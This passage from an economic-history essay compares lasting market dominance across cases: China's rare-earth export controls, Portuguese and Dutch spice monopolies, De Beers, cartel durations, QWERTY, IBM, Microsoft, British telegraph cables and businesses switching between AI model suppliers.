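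On 9 October China announced that it would extend its export rules to five more elements and, for the first time, to goods made outside China. CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), shows that a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value, which is $5 for a $5,000 component. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk.

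China suspended the October rules within weeks as part of a deal with the United States. The US government dropped a planned 100% tariff on Chinese goods, according to SMM's *China's One-Year Delay on Rare Earth Export Controls Lifts Market* (2025), but this was a small concession because President Trump had threatened the tariff in response to the October rules. The United States also suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Project Blue's *China to suspend rare earth export controls for one year* (2025) describes China's suspension as a response to this step. The United States had announced its rule on 29 September, before China's October rules, so the rule's suspension is better evidence that China gained something it would not otherwise have had.

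*From Industrial Policy to Coercion* credits rare earths with more, including lower American tariffs and Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when China promised to address American concerns about shortages. Each government had several ways to hurt the other, so it is hard to tell how much of the settlement was due to rare earths alone. But China gave up little in return. FDD (2025), an American think tank, pointed out that the April licensing system stayed in force and that China could bring back the October rules at any time.

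On 9 November 2026, a day before its suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, says the two governments were still negotiating a longer trade deal. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need a licence for each shipment of the seven elements that China restricted in April 2025.

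Other suppliers are growing. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment put critical mineral security at risk* (2026) reports that the top refiner's share fell from over 90% in 2023 to 85% in 2025 because of new American projects and higher output in Malaysia. It projects that the share will fall to 70% in 2035 if planned projects finish on time. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* expects most rival projects to reach full scale only around 2035. Even then, the refineries planned outside China could handle only about two-thirds of the ore from mines outside China, and the planned magnet factories only a third.

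The IEA estimates that meeting all demand outside China would take about $60 billion of investment over ten years, less than 1% of the value of the yearly production it considers at risk. But the companies that would pay for the refineries wouldn't suffer most from a shortage, and Chinese producers could undercut their prices.

### Why the two episodes differed

China had a larger share of rare earth mining in 2010 than in 2025, yet it got more from its position in 2025, partly because its advantage had moved to stages of production that are harder to copy. In 2010 Japan had its own magnet factories and mainly lacked raw material, which a few new mines could supply. In 2025 many foreign manufacturers lacked finished magnets. To make their own, they would have needed refineries, metal and alloy plants, and specialized equipment that few companies outside China sell. The IEA finds that this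 equipment can take several years to arrive. Foreign engineers also lack some of the practical knowledge, and China now restricts exports of the technology as well as the metals.

China also enforced its controls much better. An informal embargo on one country left room for smuggling and for resale through other countries. A licensing system requires exporters to identify the buyer, which makes diversion riskier. It also lets China approve or delay each shipment. *From Industrial Policy to Coercion* adds that the licence applications helped China map its rivals' defence industries. Officials can also relax the controls before the shortage becomes unbearable and tighten them again later, which a total embargo doesn't allow.

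In 2010 the main danger to new suppliers was cheap Chinese exports, but in 2026 China used export controls against would-be competitors directly. In June it barred exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which plans to open a magnet factory in Oklahoma in 2028. SMM's *China Hits Back* argues that losing Chinese chemicals and technical help could raise both companies' costs and delay their projects.

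Governments have also learned from 2010. The US Department of War bought about 15% of MP Materials and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet material for ten years. The guarantee should protect the company from the kind of price fall that ruined Molycorp. If China's share of refining still falls no faster than the IEA projects, a lack of equipment and skills is probably a bigger obstacle to new suppliers than the risk of low prices.

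### Times to substitution

| Supply | What other producers had when the trouble began | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrate in Germany, 1914 | A working ammonia plant | Germany managed without Chile from 1915 |
| Nitrate worldwide, 1913 | The same plant, in one country | Chile's share fell from over half to a quarter in about 16 years |
| Rubber in the US, 1942 | A known process but no large plants | Synthetic output reached 86% of earlier use in about 2 years |
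| Oil, 1973 | Large fields that were not yet producing | OPEC lost its majority in about 5 years, and the price collapsed after 12 |
| Rare-earth mining, 2010 | A disused American mine and an Australian project | China's share fell from nearly all to 60% in 14 years |
| Rare-earth refining, 2010 | Very few refineries | China still had 85% after 15 years |

These times come from economies that grew by a few per cent a year. If AI and robots could build a refinery in weeks, rivals who had them would catch up faster too, so the sixteen years for nitrate can't be compared directly with Davidson's doubling times. The order of the cases would stay the same, since a rival with a working process would still be far ahead of one that had to invent it.

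Buyers who lost their supply turned to substitutes faster than buyers who only had to pay more. Germany adopted synthetic nitrogen during the First World War while its enemies kept buying from Chile, and in the Second World War the United States built a synthetic rubber industry that made no commercial sense at pre-war prices. A seller that wants to keep its majority should therefore avoid cutting customers off completely, so China's practice of restricting exports and then granting licences may be more durable than an embargo.

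It also mattered who bore the risk that the original product would become cheap again. Private companies bore that risk in rare earths, and one went bankrupt. The American government bore it for synthetic rubber, and the plants were running within two years.

Replacement also took longer when it needed several new industries at once. A new mine does little for a carmaker if nobody outside China can turn the ore into magnets. More money could not make guayule grow faster than its biology allowed. Stockpiles can cover part of the wait and are cheap compared with the damage from a shortage. The IEA puts the net operating cost of storing a year's supply of the exposed rare-earth imports at about $200 million. But Jones's experience with rubber suggests that governments find it hard to pay for a stockpile while the supply is still arriving.

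## Whether force and a single sales channel can keep rivals out

Some sellers have removed rivals by force or bought up their output. In the sixteenth century Portugal tried to stop anyone else from shipping Asian pepper to Europe, with limited success. The Dutch East India Company then controlled nutmeg, mace and cloves for well over a century. In the twentieth century De Beers, a South African company, sold most of the world's diamonds, including many that other companies had mined.

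### Portugal and Asian pepper

Before 1500, western Europe got most of its pepper from Venice, whose merchants bought it in Egypt and Syria. Vasco da Gama opened a sea route to India around Africa in 1497–1499, and the Portuguese king made trade on it a royal monopoly. His fleets also tried to close the older routes through the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf by seizing ships that sailed without a Portuguese licence. Afonso de Albuquerque captured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Gulf, but failed to take Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea.

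Teles e Cunha (2021), in *The Carreira da Índia and the struggle for supremacy*, compares Portugal's shipments with European consumption, which stayed at roughly 1,440 to 1,540 tonnes of pepper a year. His figures imply these shares:

| Decade | Portugal's average yearly shipments (tonnes) | Share of European consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1530s and 1540s | 1,230 | 80–86% |
| 1550s and 1560s | 880 | 57–61% |
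| 1570s | 1,000 | 65–70% |
| 1580s | 1,070 | 69–74% |
| 1590s | 480 | 31–33% |
| 1610s | 430 | 28–30% |

Less certain figures for the 1510s suggest that Portugal supplied nearly all of Europe's pepper. It therefore had most of the European market for about 85 years, but never most of the world market, because Asia consumed most of its own crop. Even in the 1510s, Portugal shipped only about a fifth of Asian output to Europe in an average year.

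These shares are averages, and Portugal did worse in some years. In 1566 the Portuguese viceroy in Goa estimated that 1,000 to 1,300 tonnes of pepper had gone through the Red Sea and only 500 to 600 tonnes to Lisbon. Teles e Cunha thinks the Ottoman Empire may have kept half of the spices that reached the Mediterranean. If so, Europe got about as much pepper through the Red Sea that year as from Portugal.

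Pepper got past the blockade partly because it grew in so many places. Farmers planted it along the Indian coast and in Sumatra and Java, and they could plant more. Western Java's output rose about tenfold between the 1510s and 1554, to about 2,100 tonnes a year, which was more than all of Europe consumed. Aceh, a sultanate in northern Sumatra, became an alternative source for Europe after 1530 and repeatedly attacked the Portuguese base at Malacca, with Ottoman military help in the 1560s. The Portuguese crown also paid low prices in Asia, so other buyers could easily outbid it.

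King Manuel tried to keep spice prices high in Europe by limiting shipments. He also had settlers in Brazil uproot the Asian spice plants they had started to grow, although the ginger survived. The historian Frederic Lane thought the Portuguese had managed to charge more than Venice, since pepper cost 66% more in Antwerp in 1527 than in 1509. But most prices in Europe rose during the century as silver arrived from the Americas. O'Rourke and Williamson (2005), in *Did Vasco da Gama Matter for European Markets?*, compared spice prices with grain prices and found that spices became cheaper in real terms after the Portuguese arrived. Portugal seems to have added a second supply route to Europe while the older one stayed open.

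Portugal lost its majority share of the supply in the 1590s, when only 21 of the 36 ships that left Asia for Lisbon arrived. Mediterranean merchants briefly became the main suppliers, followed by Dutch and English companies that sailed around Africa themselves.

### Nutmeg and cloves under the Dutch

The Dutch East India Company, formed in 1602 from several competing Dutch firms, couldn't control pepper either. From the 1620s the company and its English rival brought so much to Europe that the price fell. But some other spices grew in very few places. According to the World History Encyclopedia, cloves were native to five small islands in what is now eastern Indonesia, and nutmeg to the ten Banda Islands. Mace comes from the same fruit as nutmeg. Teles e Cunha cites a Portuguese estimate that the Bandas produced roughly 1,000 to 1,500 tonnes of nutmeg a year in the 1510s.

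The company first tried to control the nutmeg trade by contract, pressing Bandanese leaders to promise to sell to nobody else. The islanders went on trading with English and Asian merchants, who often offered better terms. According to Het Scheepvaartmuseum, the Dutch maritime museum, the company treated this as a breach of contract and sent a punitive expedition in 1621 under its governor-general, Jan Pieterszoon Coen. Coen's troops conquered the largest island. About 15,000 people had lived in the Banda Islands, and by a common estimate only about 1,000 remained after the killings, starvation, enslavement and flight that followed.

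The company then divided the land into plantations, which settlers ran with slave labour. Hsu (2021), in *The Perkeniersstelsel*, describes this system as a means of securing the monopoly. The planters had to sell their whole crop to the company at a price it set, and they relied on it for food and more enslaved workers. England gave up its claim to one of the islands, Run, in the 1667 peace treaty that left it in possession of Manhattan.

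Cloves were harder to control because they grew over a wider area under several rulers. In 1652 the company agreed to pay the sultan of Ternate a yearly sum for cutting down the clove trees in his territory. It allowed cultivation only on Ambon and a few neighbouring islands, where it had forts. Many people resisted, and the company fought them until 1656. Afterwards it regularly sent fleets of large canoes, rowed by Ambonese villagers as compulsory service, to find and fell any clove trees growing elsewhere. In the late 1660s it also defeated Makassar, a port where foreign merchants had been buying smuggled cloves.

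A good harvest could still produce more spice than the company wanted to sell, so the company burned some of its stock. The French naturalist Valmont de Bomare described a great bonfire of spices in Amsterdam in 1760. Burning stock can pay if a surplus has pushed the price so low that buyers hardly respond to changes in it. If the elasticity of demand at that price is 0.5, destroying a tenth of the stock raises the price by about 20%, and the remaining nine-tenths sell for 8% more than the whole stock would have.

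This kind of control affected prices for a long time. In *Globalization in the Early Modern Era*, De Zwart (2016) used the company's records to compare prices in Asia and Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Competition between merchants brought Asian and European prices closer together for many goods, but how close they came depended partly on the company's ability to control the market.

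The company had to pay for forts, garrisons and patrols whether or not spices sold well, and the spice trade they protected was small. By the eighteenth century, textiles, tea and coffee mattered far more in Europe's trade with Asia, and the company had no monopoly on them.

The Dutch East India Company's control of cloves and nutmeg depended on nobody growing the trees elsewhere. Pierre Poivre, a French administrator on Mauritius, organized voyages that brought back smuggled seedlings in 1770 and 1772. This didn't end Dutch dominance at once, because the trees take years to bear a full crop and many of the first ones died. In 1796, when the Netherlands had become an ally of revolutionary France, British forces captured Ambon and Banda. They returned the islands a few years later but occupied them again from 1810 to 1817, and took seedlings to Penang and other British colonies. By the middle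 of the nineteenth century, Zanzibar had become the leading producer of cloves.

The company had controlled the world's nutmeg for about 175 years and its cloves for about 140. It is hard to say how much longer the monopoly would have lasted without the war, but once the trees were growing in French and British colonies, the company could no longer protect it by cutting down trees on nearby islands.

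### De Beers and diamonds

De Beers controlled the diamond trade with contracts and money. Cecil Rhodes merged the main mines at Kimberley, in South Africa, into De Beers in 1888. Prospectors soon found diamonds elsewhere in southern Africa, which reduced the company's share of mining. The Oppenheimer family, which controlled De Beers from the 1920s, responded by buying other producers' diamonds, so the company's dominance came to depend more on sales than on mining.

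Spar (2006), in *Continuity and Change in the International Diamond Market*, suggests that the resulting cartel may be the most successful and longest-lasting in the world. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, a survey of research on cartels, put the leading seller's share at nearly 100% in 1880 and 80% in 1994. The 1880 date seems about ten years too early, since Rhodes had not yet taken over his main competitors.

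De Beers bought rough (uncut) diamonds from each producer under contracts that set the producer's share of total sales. About ten times a year, it offered a chosen group of dealers boxes of mixed stones at prices it set. Dealers who turned down a box risked losing their place in the group. When demand was weak, De Beers bought less from every producer and stored some of what it bought, then sold the stock when demand recovered.

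In most cartels, each member could sell more by secretly undercutting the agreed price, and the others may not notice until the agreement has collapsed. A single sales channel helps prevent this because a producer that sells everything to one agency has no customers of its own to offer a discount.

Producers could still leave De Beers's sales channel. Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, did so in 1981. It mined mainly cheap diamonds for industrial use. Soon after it left, a large quantity of similar diamonds came onto the market, the price fell sharply, and Zaire returned in 1983. Observers concluded that De Beers had flooded the market from its stockpile. This would have cost De Beers little, because it made most of its money from gems, whose price didn't depend on that of industrial diamonds.

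De Beers had less control over speculation by dealers. In the late 1970s many of them, especially in Israel, hoarded diamonds as protection against inflation. De Beers added surcharges to its prices and stopped supplying some of the hoarders, but prices soared and then collapsed anyway. Boyajian's *An Economic Review of the Past Decade in Diamonds* describes these swings as the most extreme since the Great Depression.

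From about 1990 De Beers faced producers that were too large to punish. The Soviet Union had sold most of its diamonds through De Beers for decades, but after the country broke up, Russia sold more and more stones outside the agreement. Australia's Argyle mine, the largest in the world by volume, stopped selling through De Beers in 1996 and sold directly to dealers and cutters instead. Canada's first big diamond mine opened in 1998, and its owners sold much of their output independently. *A Review of the Political and Economic Forces Shaping Today's Diamond Industry* (Shor 2005) attributes the restructuring of the rough-diamond market to these new sources and to upheavals in Russia and several African countries. De Beers was holding back its own stones to support a price at which others sold freely, much as Saudi Arabia had done with oil.

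In 2000 De Beers announced that it would stop trying to manage the whole diamond market. It ran down its stockpile and, according to *An Era of Sweeping Change in Diamond and Colored Stone Production* (Shor and Weldon, 2010), gave up its role as a single-channel seller. This created the first competitive market in rough diamonds for over a century.

Competition law then made it hard to go back. De Beers pleaded guilty in 2004 to an American charge of fixing the price of industrial diamonds, and in 2006 it promised European regulators that it would phase out its purchases from Alrosa, the main Russian producer. Its share of world sales had probably dropped below half by the end of that decade.

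Since then laboratory-grown diamonds have become a serious competitor. Factories in any country can make them in weeks, so owning mines or buying up their output doesn't give anyone control of the supply. Anglo American, the mining company that owns 85% of De Beers, put it up for sale in May 2024 as part of a restructuring. Mining Weekly's *Botswana says Anglo picks De Beers buyer* (2026) attributes the restructuring to falling diamond prices and the growing popularity of synthetic stones.

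By July 2026 Anglo American was discussing a sale of De Beers for about $1 billion, according to Mining Weekly's *Anglo said to be in talks to sell De Beers* (2026). It had written down the company's value three times in three years, most recently to $2.3 billion. In 2011 it agreed to pay the Oppenheimers $5.1 billion for 40% of the company.

The likely buyer of De Beers is the Global Diamond Consortium, led by Gareth Penny, a former chief executive of the company. *Consortium moves to finalise De Beers acquisition from Anglo American* (Mckay, 2026) reported on 9 November that the group was completing the agreements with Botswana's support. Botswana's stake would rise to about 25% (MiningMX, *Botswana Nears Agreement to Increase De Beers Stake*, 2026), and Angola plans to buy another 10% (Mishra, *Angola to buy 10% stake in De Beers*, 2026). The two diamond-producing states could together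 own about a third of the company.

The consortium leading the bid for De Beers wants to revive demand for natural diamonds through marketing, according to MiningMX's *Consortium leading De Beers bid plans marketing push to counter lab-grown gems* (2026). De Beers did this very successfully in the twentieth century, when it sold most of the world's diamonds and so received most of the benefit. Now much of the gain would go to its competitors.

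### How long cartels usually last

Few cartels last nearly as long as De Beers did. Levenstein and Suslow compared studies that each covered many cartels and found average durations of 3.7 to 10 years. About an eighth to three-eighths of the cartels in these studies lasted ten years or more, while others collapsed within months.

They also looked at detailed histories of 19 industries, which had 50 cartels between them. The median lasted six years but the average was 14, because a few lasted for generations. These are some of the industries:

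| Industry | Number of cartels | Average duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | 2 | 60 |
| Ocean shipping | 3 | 51 |
| South African cement | 1 | 40 |
| Potash | 8 | 9.4 |
| Tea | 2 | 3.5 |
| Railroads in the US Midwest | 3 | 1.7 |

The diamond cartel lasted 100 years before its first breakdown. But historians tend to choose industries with long or eventful histories, and many of the larger samples contain only cartels that prosecutors caught. Levenstein and Suslow also left out cartels run by states, such as OPEC. They cite a finding that more than 60% of new American firms left their industry within five years, so an average duration of about five years doesn't make cartels unusually fragile.

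New competitors ended just over a third of the 50 cartels in the 19 industry histories, and disputes over how to divide the market ended about a quarter. War ended 15%, and legal action a little over 10%. Secret price-cutting, which Stigler argued in 1964 was the main threat to cartels, ended only three. The larger studies attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to cheating and disagreement, but they count the two together and were done with less access to the cartels' internal records.

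The evidence on joint sales agencies is favourable but mixed. Seven of the 19 industries used one, and most of these were among the more successful. The economist Andrew Dick found that a joint sales agency made American export cartels less likely to fail. Yet the typical cartel with an agency in his sample lasted 4.5 years, compared with 7.4 for the typical cartel without one. Levenstein and Suslow suspect that many of the cartels without an agency weren't really fixing prices and so had less to quarrel about.

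Attacks on newcomers can work when the newcomer is weak. A study of 47 attempts to enter merchant shipping routes found that the established cartels accepted some entrants and fought others, typically by halving their prices for about three months. The price cuts worked against smaller and poorer companies. Punishing a cartel's own members seems to be a sign of instability. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2011) found that cartels that used such punishment were less stable. It also found that cartels broke up more often after 1995, when competition authorities expanded their enforcement.

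### When exclusion works

| | Peak share | Years above half | What held the share up | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portugal, pepper sold in Europe | Nearly 100% in the 1510s | About 85 | The Cape route, licences and blockades | Lost ships, leaks through the Red Sea, and Dutch and English competition |
| Dutch company, the world's nutmeg | Nearly 100% | About 175 | Conquest of the only growing area | British occupation and trees planted elsewhere |
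| Dutch company, the world's cloves | Nearly 100% | About 140 | Felling of trees outside a few islands | The same |
| De Beers, rough diamond sales | Nearly 100% around 1890 | About a century, with interruptions | Contracts with other producers and a stockpile | Large new producers, then competition law |

The clearest evidence is that the Dutch company could control the nutmeg trade but not the pepper trade. It had the same ships and was equally willing to use force in both, but it could occupy every island where nutmeg grew, while pepper farmers worked along thousands of kilometres of coast. Nineteenth-century American salt producers had a similar difficulty. They tried many legal and illegal ways to keep others out, but salt was so easy to produce that each arrangement collapsed within a year or two.

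Producers are also easier to monitor when there are few of them. De Beers could check a few large mines and one list of dealers, and the Dutch could search a limited group of islands by canoe. When a good can be produced almost anywhere, as laboratory-grown diamonds can, a would-be monopolist has no particular place to watch.

The size of the rival also matters. Punishing Zaire cost De Beers little, but doing the same to Russia, which sold large numbers of gems, would have lowered the value of De Beers' own sales and stockpile.

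The leading country Davidson describes would have to stop its technology from spreading. The Dutch company kept trees from spreading for about 150 years, but it could see the trees and cut them down. A country can't remove an idea that its rivals already know, though it may be able to guard the few factories that make an essential machine.

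## Whether networks and standards hold a majority in place

The Dutch East India Company needed soldiers to stop people from buying nutmeg elsewhere. The owner of a network or a standard may not need force, because customers who leave lose touch with other users or have to learn new skills and replace their software. In Arthur's model, this can give one technology the whole market, but economists disagree about how often it happens, and their best-known dispute is about the typewriter keyboard.

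### The keyboard dispute

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard, named for the letters at its top left, became the English standard largely by chance. Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, arranged the keys around 1870 so that the metal arms of his typewriter would jam less often. The gun maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 in the United States. Rivals soon built typewriters that didn't have the jamming problem, and some of these had a more sensible layout.

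QWERTY won in the 1890s because the inventors of touch typing had adapted their method to Remington's keyboard, which used that layout. Typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in most offices, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Typists could not easily relearn, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so Remington's main rivals began to offer QWERTY too.

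David called the result standardization "on the wrong system". His evidence was a keyboard layout that August Dvorak and a colleague patented in 1932. US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that typists who switched to it became so much faster that the retraining paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They pointed out flaws in a Navy trial that had favoured Dvorak's layout, and which Dvorak seems to have helped oversee. Earle Strong ran a later trial in 1956 for the agency that manages US government offices. According to the reference article *Dvorak keyboard layout*, Strong's typists needed 100 hours of training on the new layout to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside equally able typists who practised on QWERTY, and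 the Dvorak group did no better. Dvorak's supporters reply that Liebowitz and Margolis left out important facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

The Navy's result is hard to reconcile with how employers behaved. David explained that firms don't like to pay for skills that workers can take to another job. But if retraining paid for itself in ten days, a firm would gain even from typists who left after a month. If retraining instead took 100 hours and made a typist 5% faster, the employer would need 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work, to recover the lost time. A slightly better layout could therefore fail to spread without anyone making a mistake.

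Other evidence counts against the idea that markets often get stuck with bad products. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes a 2009 laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for groups that stayed with an inferior product and found none. But a laboratory can't easily reproduce the years people spend learning a skill.

David's history of QWERTY has held up better than his verdict on it. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, tested some of the stories about the keyboard's origins and found strong support for David's arguments. Both sides agree that QWERTY has been the standard for more than a century, and for judging how long a majority lasts, this matters more than whether Dvorak's layout was better. But the keyboard didn't give Remington a lasting majority, because its rivals could copy the layout.

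### IBM's mainframes

IBM owned the standard its customers depended on. In 1964 it introduced System/360, a family of mainframes, the large computers that handle the central records of banks, airlines and governments. All the machines could run the same programs, so a customer could move to a bigger one without rewriting its software. Switching to another manufacturer meant rewriting the software, which cost more with every program the customer added.

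IBM seems to have kept its majority in mainframes for over sixty years without binding customers to long contracts. It preferred to lease its computers, and customers could cancel with 30 days' notice, according to *IBM fighting the Plug-Compatible Manufacturers*. The available figures for IBM's position measure slightly different things. The same history puts its share of the computer market at 74% in 1964. The Chip Letter's *How Big was IBM?* estimates that it had 70–80% of the mainframe market in the 1960s and 60–70% at the start of the 1980s. *Mainframes Market Overview*, a trade survey from about 1990, gives it 64% of large systems, against 22% for Unisys, its nearest rival. By 2010, about 90% of mainframe applications ran on IBM hardware and software, according to VoxEU.

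The most effective competitors in mainframes made computers that could run IBM's software. Amdahl, whose founder had been the chief architect of System/360, gained more than a tenth of the market this way in the early 1980s. But most of these competitors eventually left the business, and IBM stopped licensing its software for other companies' machines. One small manufacturer, Platform Solutions, complained to the European Commission, and IBM bought the company in 2008. According to VoxEU, IBM kept raising its mainframe prices while other computers got cheaper.

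By then mainframes were a small part of computing. In response to a European investigation, IBM pointed out that mainframes made up 0.02% of the servers shipped in 2009 and less than 10% of server revenue, according to techpartner.news' *EC accuses IBM of mainframe market abuse*. The business was still valuable, and ServeTheHome's *IBM Expands z17 and LinuxONE 5 Mainframe Lineups* reports that IBM's mainframe sales in 2025 were the best in two decades.

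Cheap microprocessors ended IBM's dominance of the computer industry. In 1970 IBM sold a mainframe with 112 kilobytes of memory for about $700,000, and in 1981 its first personal computer, with 16 kilobytes, cost about $1,500. Crandall and Jackson (2011) use these prices in *Antitrust in High-Tech Industries* to show how much the industry changed during the government's antitrust suit against IBM. Most buyers of the new machines had no mainframe software to lose, so IBM's old advantage didn't stop them from buying from other companies.

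### IBM and the personal computer

IBM saw the opportunity and at first exploited it very successfully. In *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012) therefore reject the common explanation that IBM's managers were complacent. They blame diseconomies of scope, which arise when two businesses do worse under one owner than they would separately. This can happen when the businesses must share something, such as the company's reputation, but each needs it in a different form.

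In 1980 IBM set up an independent division in Boca Raton, Florida, and gave it about a year to produce a personal computer. The division bought its processor from Intel and its operating system from Microsoft, then a firm of about thirty people. It published technical details so that others could write software and make accessories, and it sold the machine through Sears and other retailers. By 1984 the division had revenue of more than $4 billion, which would have made it the third-largest computer company in the world if it had been a separate company.

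The division's success caused conflict with the rest of IBM. Personal computer firms released products quickly and expected some to fail, whereas mainframe customers paid IBM for reliability. When a cheap home model, the PCjr, flopped in 1984, the mainframe managers complained that it was damaging IBM's reputation. IBM's own salespeople resented losing commissions to Sears. By early 1985 senior managers had ended the division's independence and required it to consult the other divisions before releasing anything.

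Other companies could build compatible computers from the same parts, and they now moved faster than IBM. Compaq, not IBM, sold the first one with Intel's 80386 processor. IBM tried to regain control with a new design that wouldn't accept existing expansion cards. Its main feature helped personal computers exchange data with mainframes, but few buyers wanted to do that yet. In 1988 nine rival manufacturers agreed on a design that accepted the existing cards.

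IBM might have lost its lead anyway, since any manufacturer could buy the same processor and operating system. Bresnahan and colleagues accept that nobody can say how an independent division would have done. But they explain why IBM's size and experience didn't help it more, which would puzzle anyone who expects a dominant firm to take over each new market.

### Microsoft and the internet

Microsoft gained the control over personal computers that IBM had lost. People bought computers that ran its operating system, Windows, because most programs worked on it, and developers wrote for Windows because most people had it. This is a network effect, in which a product becomes more useful as more people use it. In 1999, the judge in Microsoft's antitrust trial found that the company had held more than 90% of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers in every year of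 the previous decade.

The web threatened this position because a program that ran in a browser could work on any computer. Microsoft responded by creating a separate internet group, which grew to more than 4,000 people, to compete with Netscape's browser. The group soon wanted things that hurt Windows. To reach as many people as possible, its browser had to run on Apple's computers and on old versions of Windows, while the Windows managers wanted to save it for people who bought the new version. The internet provider AOL agreed to distribute the browser only after Microsoft gave AOL a place on the Windows desktop. The deal badly damaged MSN, Microsoft's own online service.

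After Microsoft beat Netscape, it put the browser under the control of the Windows division. Many people who had wanted to build internet businesses left. The decision protected Windows and Office, the two most profitable products in the industry, so Bresnahan and colleagues don't call it a mistake. But Google, Facebook and others built the largest businesses on the web.

Windows still runs most desktop and laptop computers, but phones became the most common way to use the internet, and in 2017 Google's Android overtook Windows as the operating system behind the most web traffic. Microsoft later became one of the largest cloud computing companies and an early investor in OpenAI, so a firm that misses one platform can still succeed on a later one. Profits from Windows and Office helped pay for the cloud business and the investment in OpenAI.

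The government sued both companies, but the suits don't explain much of what happened. In 1969 the government accused IBM of monopolizing general-purpose computers. It dropped the case in 1982, and by then the market had changed completely. Crandall and Jackson note that IBM's shares rose by 60% between January 1969 and January 1981, compared with 17% for the stock market. The shares began to lag a few years after the suit ended, when personal computers were taking over. The law professor William Kovacic has argued that the suit distracted IBM's managers and made them more cautious, which may have helped its new rivals a little.

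Microsoft lost the case over its efforts to crush Netscape. An appeals court overturned an order to break up the company, and a settlement required it to give up some sales practices and share technical information with competitors. These terms may have made it harder for Microsoft to use Windows against the companies that came after Netscape, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the web itself.

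### Britain's telegraph cables

A state can also hold the majority of a network. British companies laid the first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic in 1866, and their cables reached India in 1870 and Australia soon after. By the early 1890s Britain owned about two-thirds of the world's submarine cable by length. Other countries then built more of their own, but Britain still had about 56% in 1908.

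Undersea telegraph cables were expensive, and a new one was worth more if it joined a network that already reached most major ports. British firms made most of the cable and owned most of the ships that could lay and repair it. The empire provided islands and harbours where cables could come ashore. In 1902 Britain and its dominions completed the All-Red Line, a route around the world that landed almost entirely on British territory. Private investors had shown little interest in its last section, across the Pacific, so the governments paid for it.

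Britain used this network against Germany in the First World War. Within hours of declaring war in August 1914, it sent a ship to cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. Germany then had to send its overseas messages by radio or over other countries' cables, many of which passed through Britain. British censors read commercial telegrams to find out who was trading with Germany, which helped Britain enforce its naval blockade.

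The most famous message they caught was a January 1917 telegram in which Arthur Zimmermann, Germany's foreign minister, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Germany had sent it over an American diplomatic line that ran through London. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war that April.

In an essay comparing the cables with AI, Reddy emphasizes that this kind of power was flexible. Britain could delay, read or block a message without announcing a policy, and other countries often couldn't prove what it had done. But Britain could never completely isolate Germany, because a powerful radio station near Berlin could reach the United States. The cables also gave Britain no lasting advantage in production. American and German industry both overtook British industry while Britain owned most of the network.

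Other governments had now seen how dangerous it was to rely on British cables. American companies laid more of their own after the war, and by 1923 Britain's share had fallen to about half. Then short-wave radio, which cost far less to build and run, took so much business from the cable companies that Britain merged its overseas cable and radio services in 1929. Reddy concludes that Britain's advantage lasted only while the alternatives were expensive or inferior.

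| | Peak share | Years above half | What held the share up | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, mainframes | 70–80% in the 1960s, and perhaps more since | Over 60 so far | Customers' existing programs | |
| Microsoft, operating systems for personal computers | Over 90% in the 1990s | Over 35 so far | Programs written for Windows | |
| Britain, submarine telegraph cable | About two-thirds around 1890 | About 50 | Cable factories, ships, landing sites and an existing network | Foreign cables |

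In all three cases the majority lasted for decades, but a new technology made it less important. The new technology also attracted many people who had never used the old one and had nothing to lose by choosing another supplier.

### Switching between AI models

A business that uses an AI model usually sends requests to the developer over the internet and pays by usage. It can often switch to another developer's model by editing a few lines of code. Korinek and Vipra pointed out that it also gains little when other businesses choose the same model. AI developers therefore seem to lack the advantages that IBM and Microsoft had. However, few of IBM's customers left, even though they too could do so with a month's notice.

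Businesses don't change AI suppliers often. In a 2025 survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, 11% of businesses had switched suppliers in the past year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. If a supplier lost 11% of its customers every year and none came back, it would lose half of them in about six years.

Yet OpenAI's share of the business market halved much faster than that. Menlo Ventures put it at 50% in 2023 and 34% in 2024 (Willison 2024), and at 25% in mid-2025 (BigDATAwire). Anthropic's share rose from 12% to 24% and then to 32%.

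Growth explains much of the difference. Total business spending rose from $3.5 billion in November 2024 to $8.4 billion in mid-2025. If Menlo's percentages are shares of spending, OpenAI's revenue from these customers rose from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion while its share fell by nine points. A supplier can keep nearly all of its customers and still lose its majority if most new spending goes to competitors. Lock-in will protect AI developers' shares better when market growth slows.

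Another survey, run by Andreessen Horowitz, put OpenAI in first place. It covered 100 very large companies, and OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), which reports the survey, describes the market as an "emerging oligopoly". Neither survey is a reliable guide to the leader's exact share, because each put a company its sponsor had invested in first. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz has invested in OpenAI.

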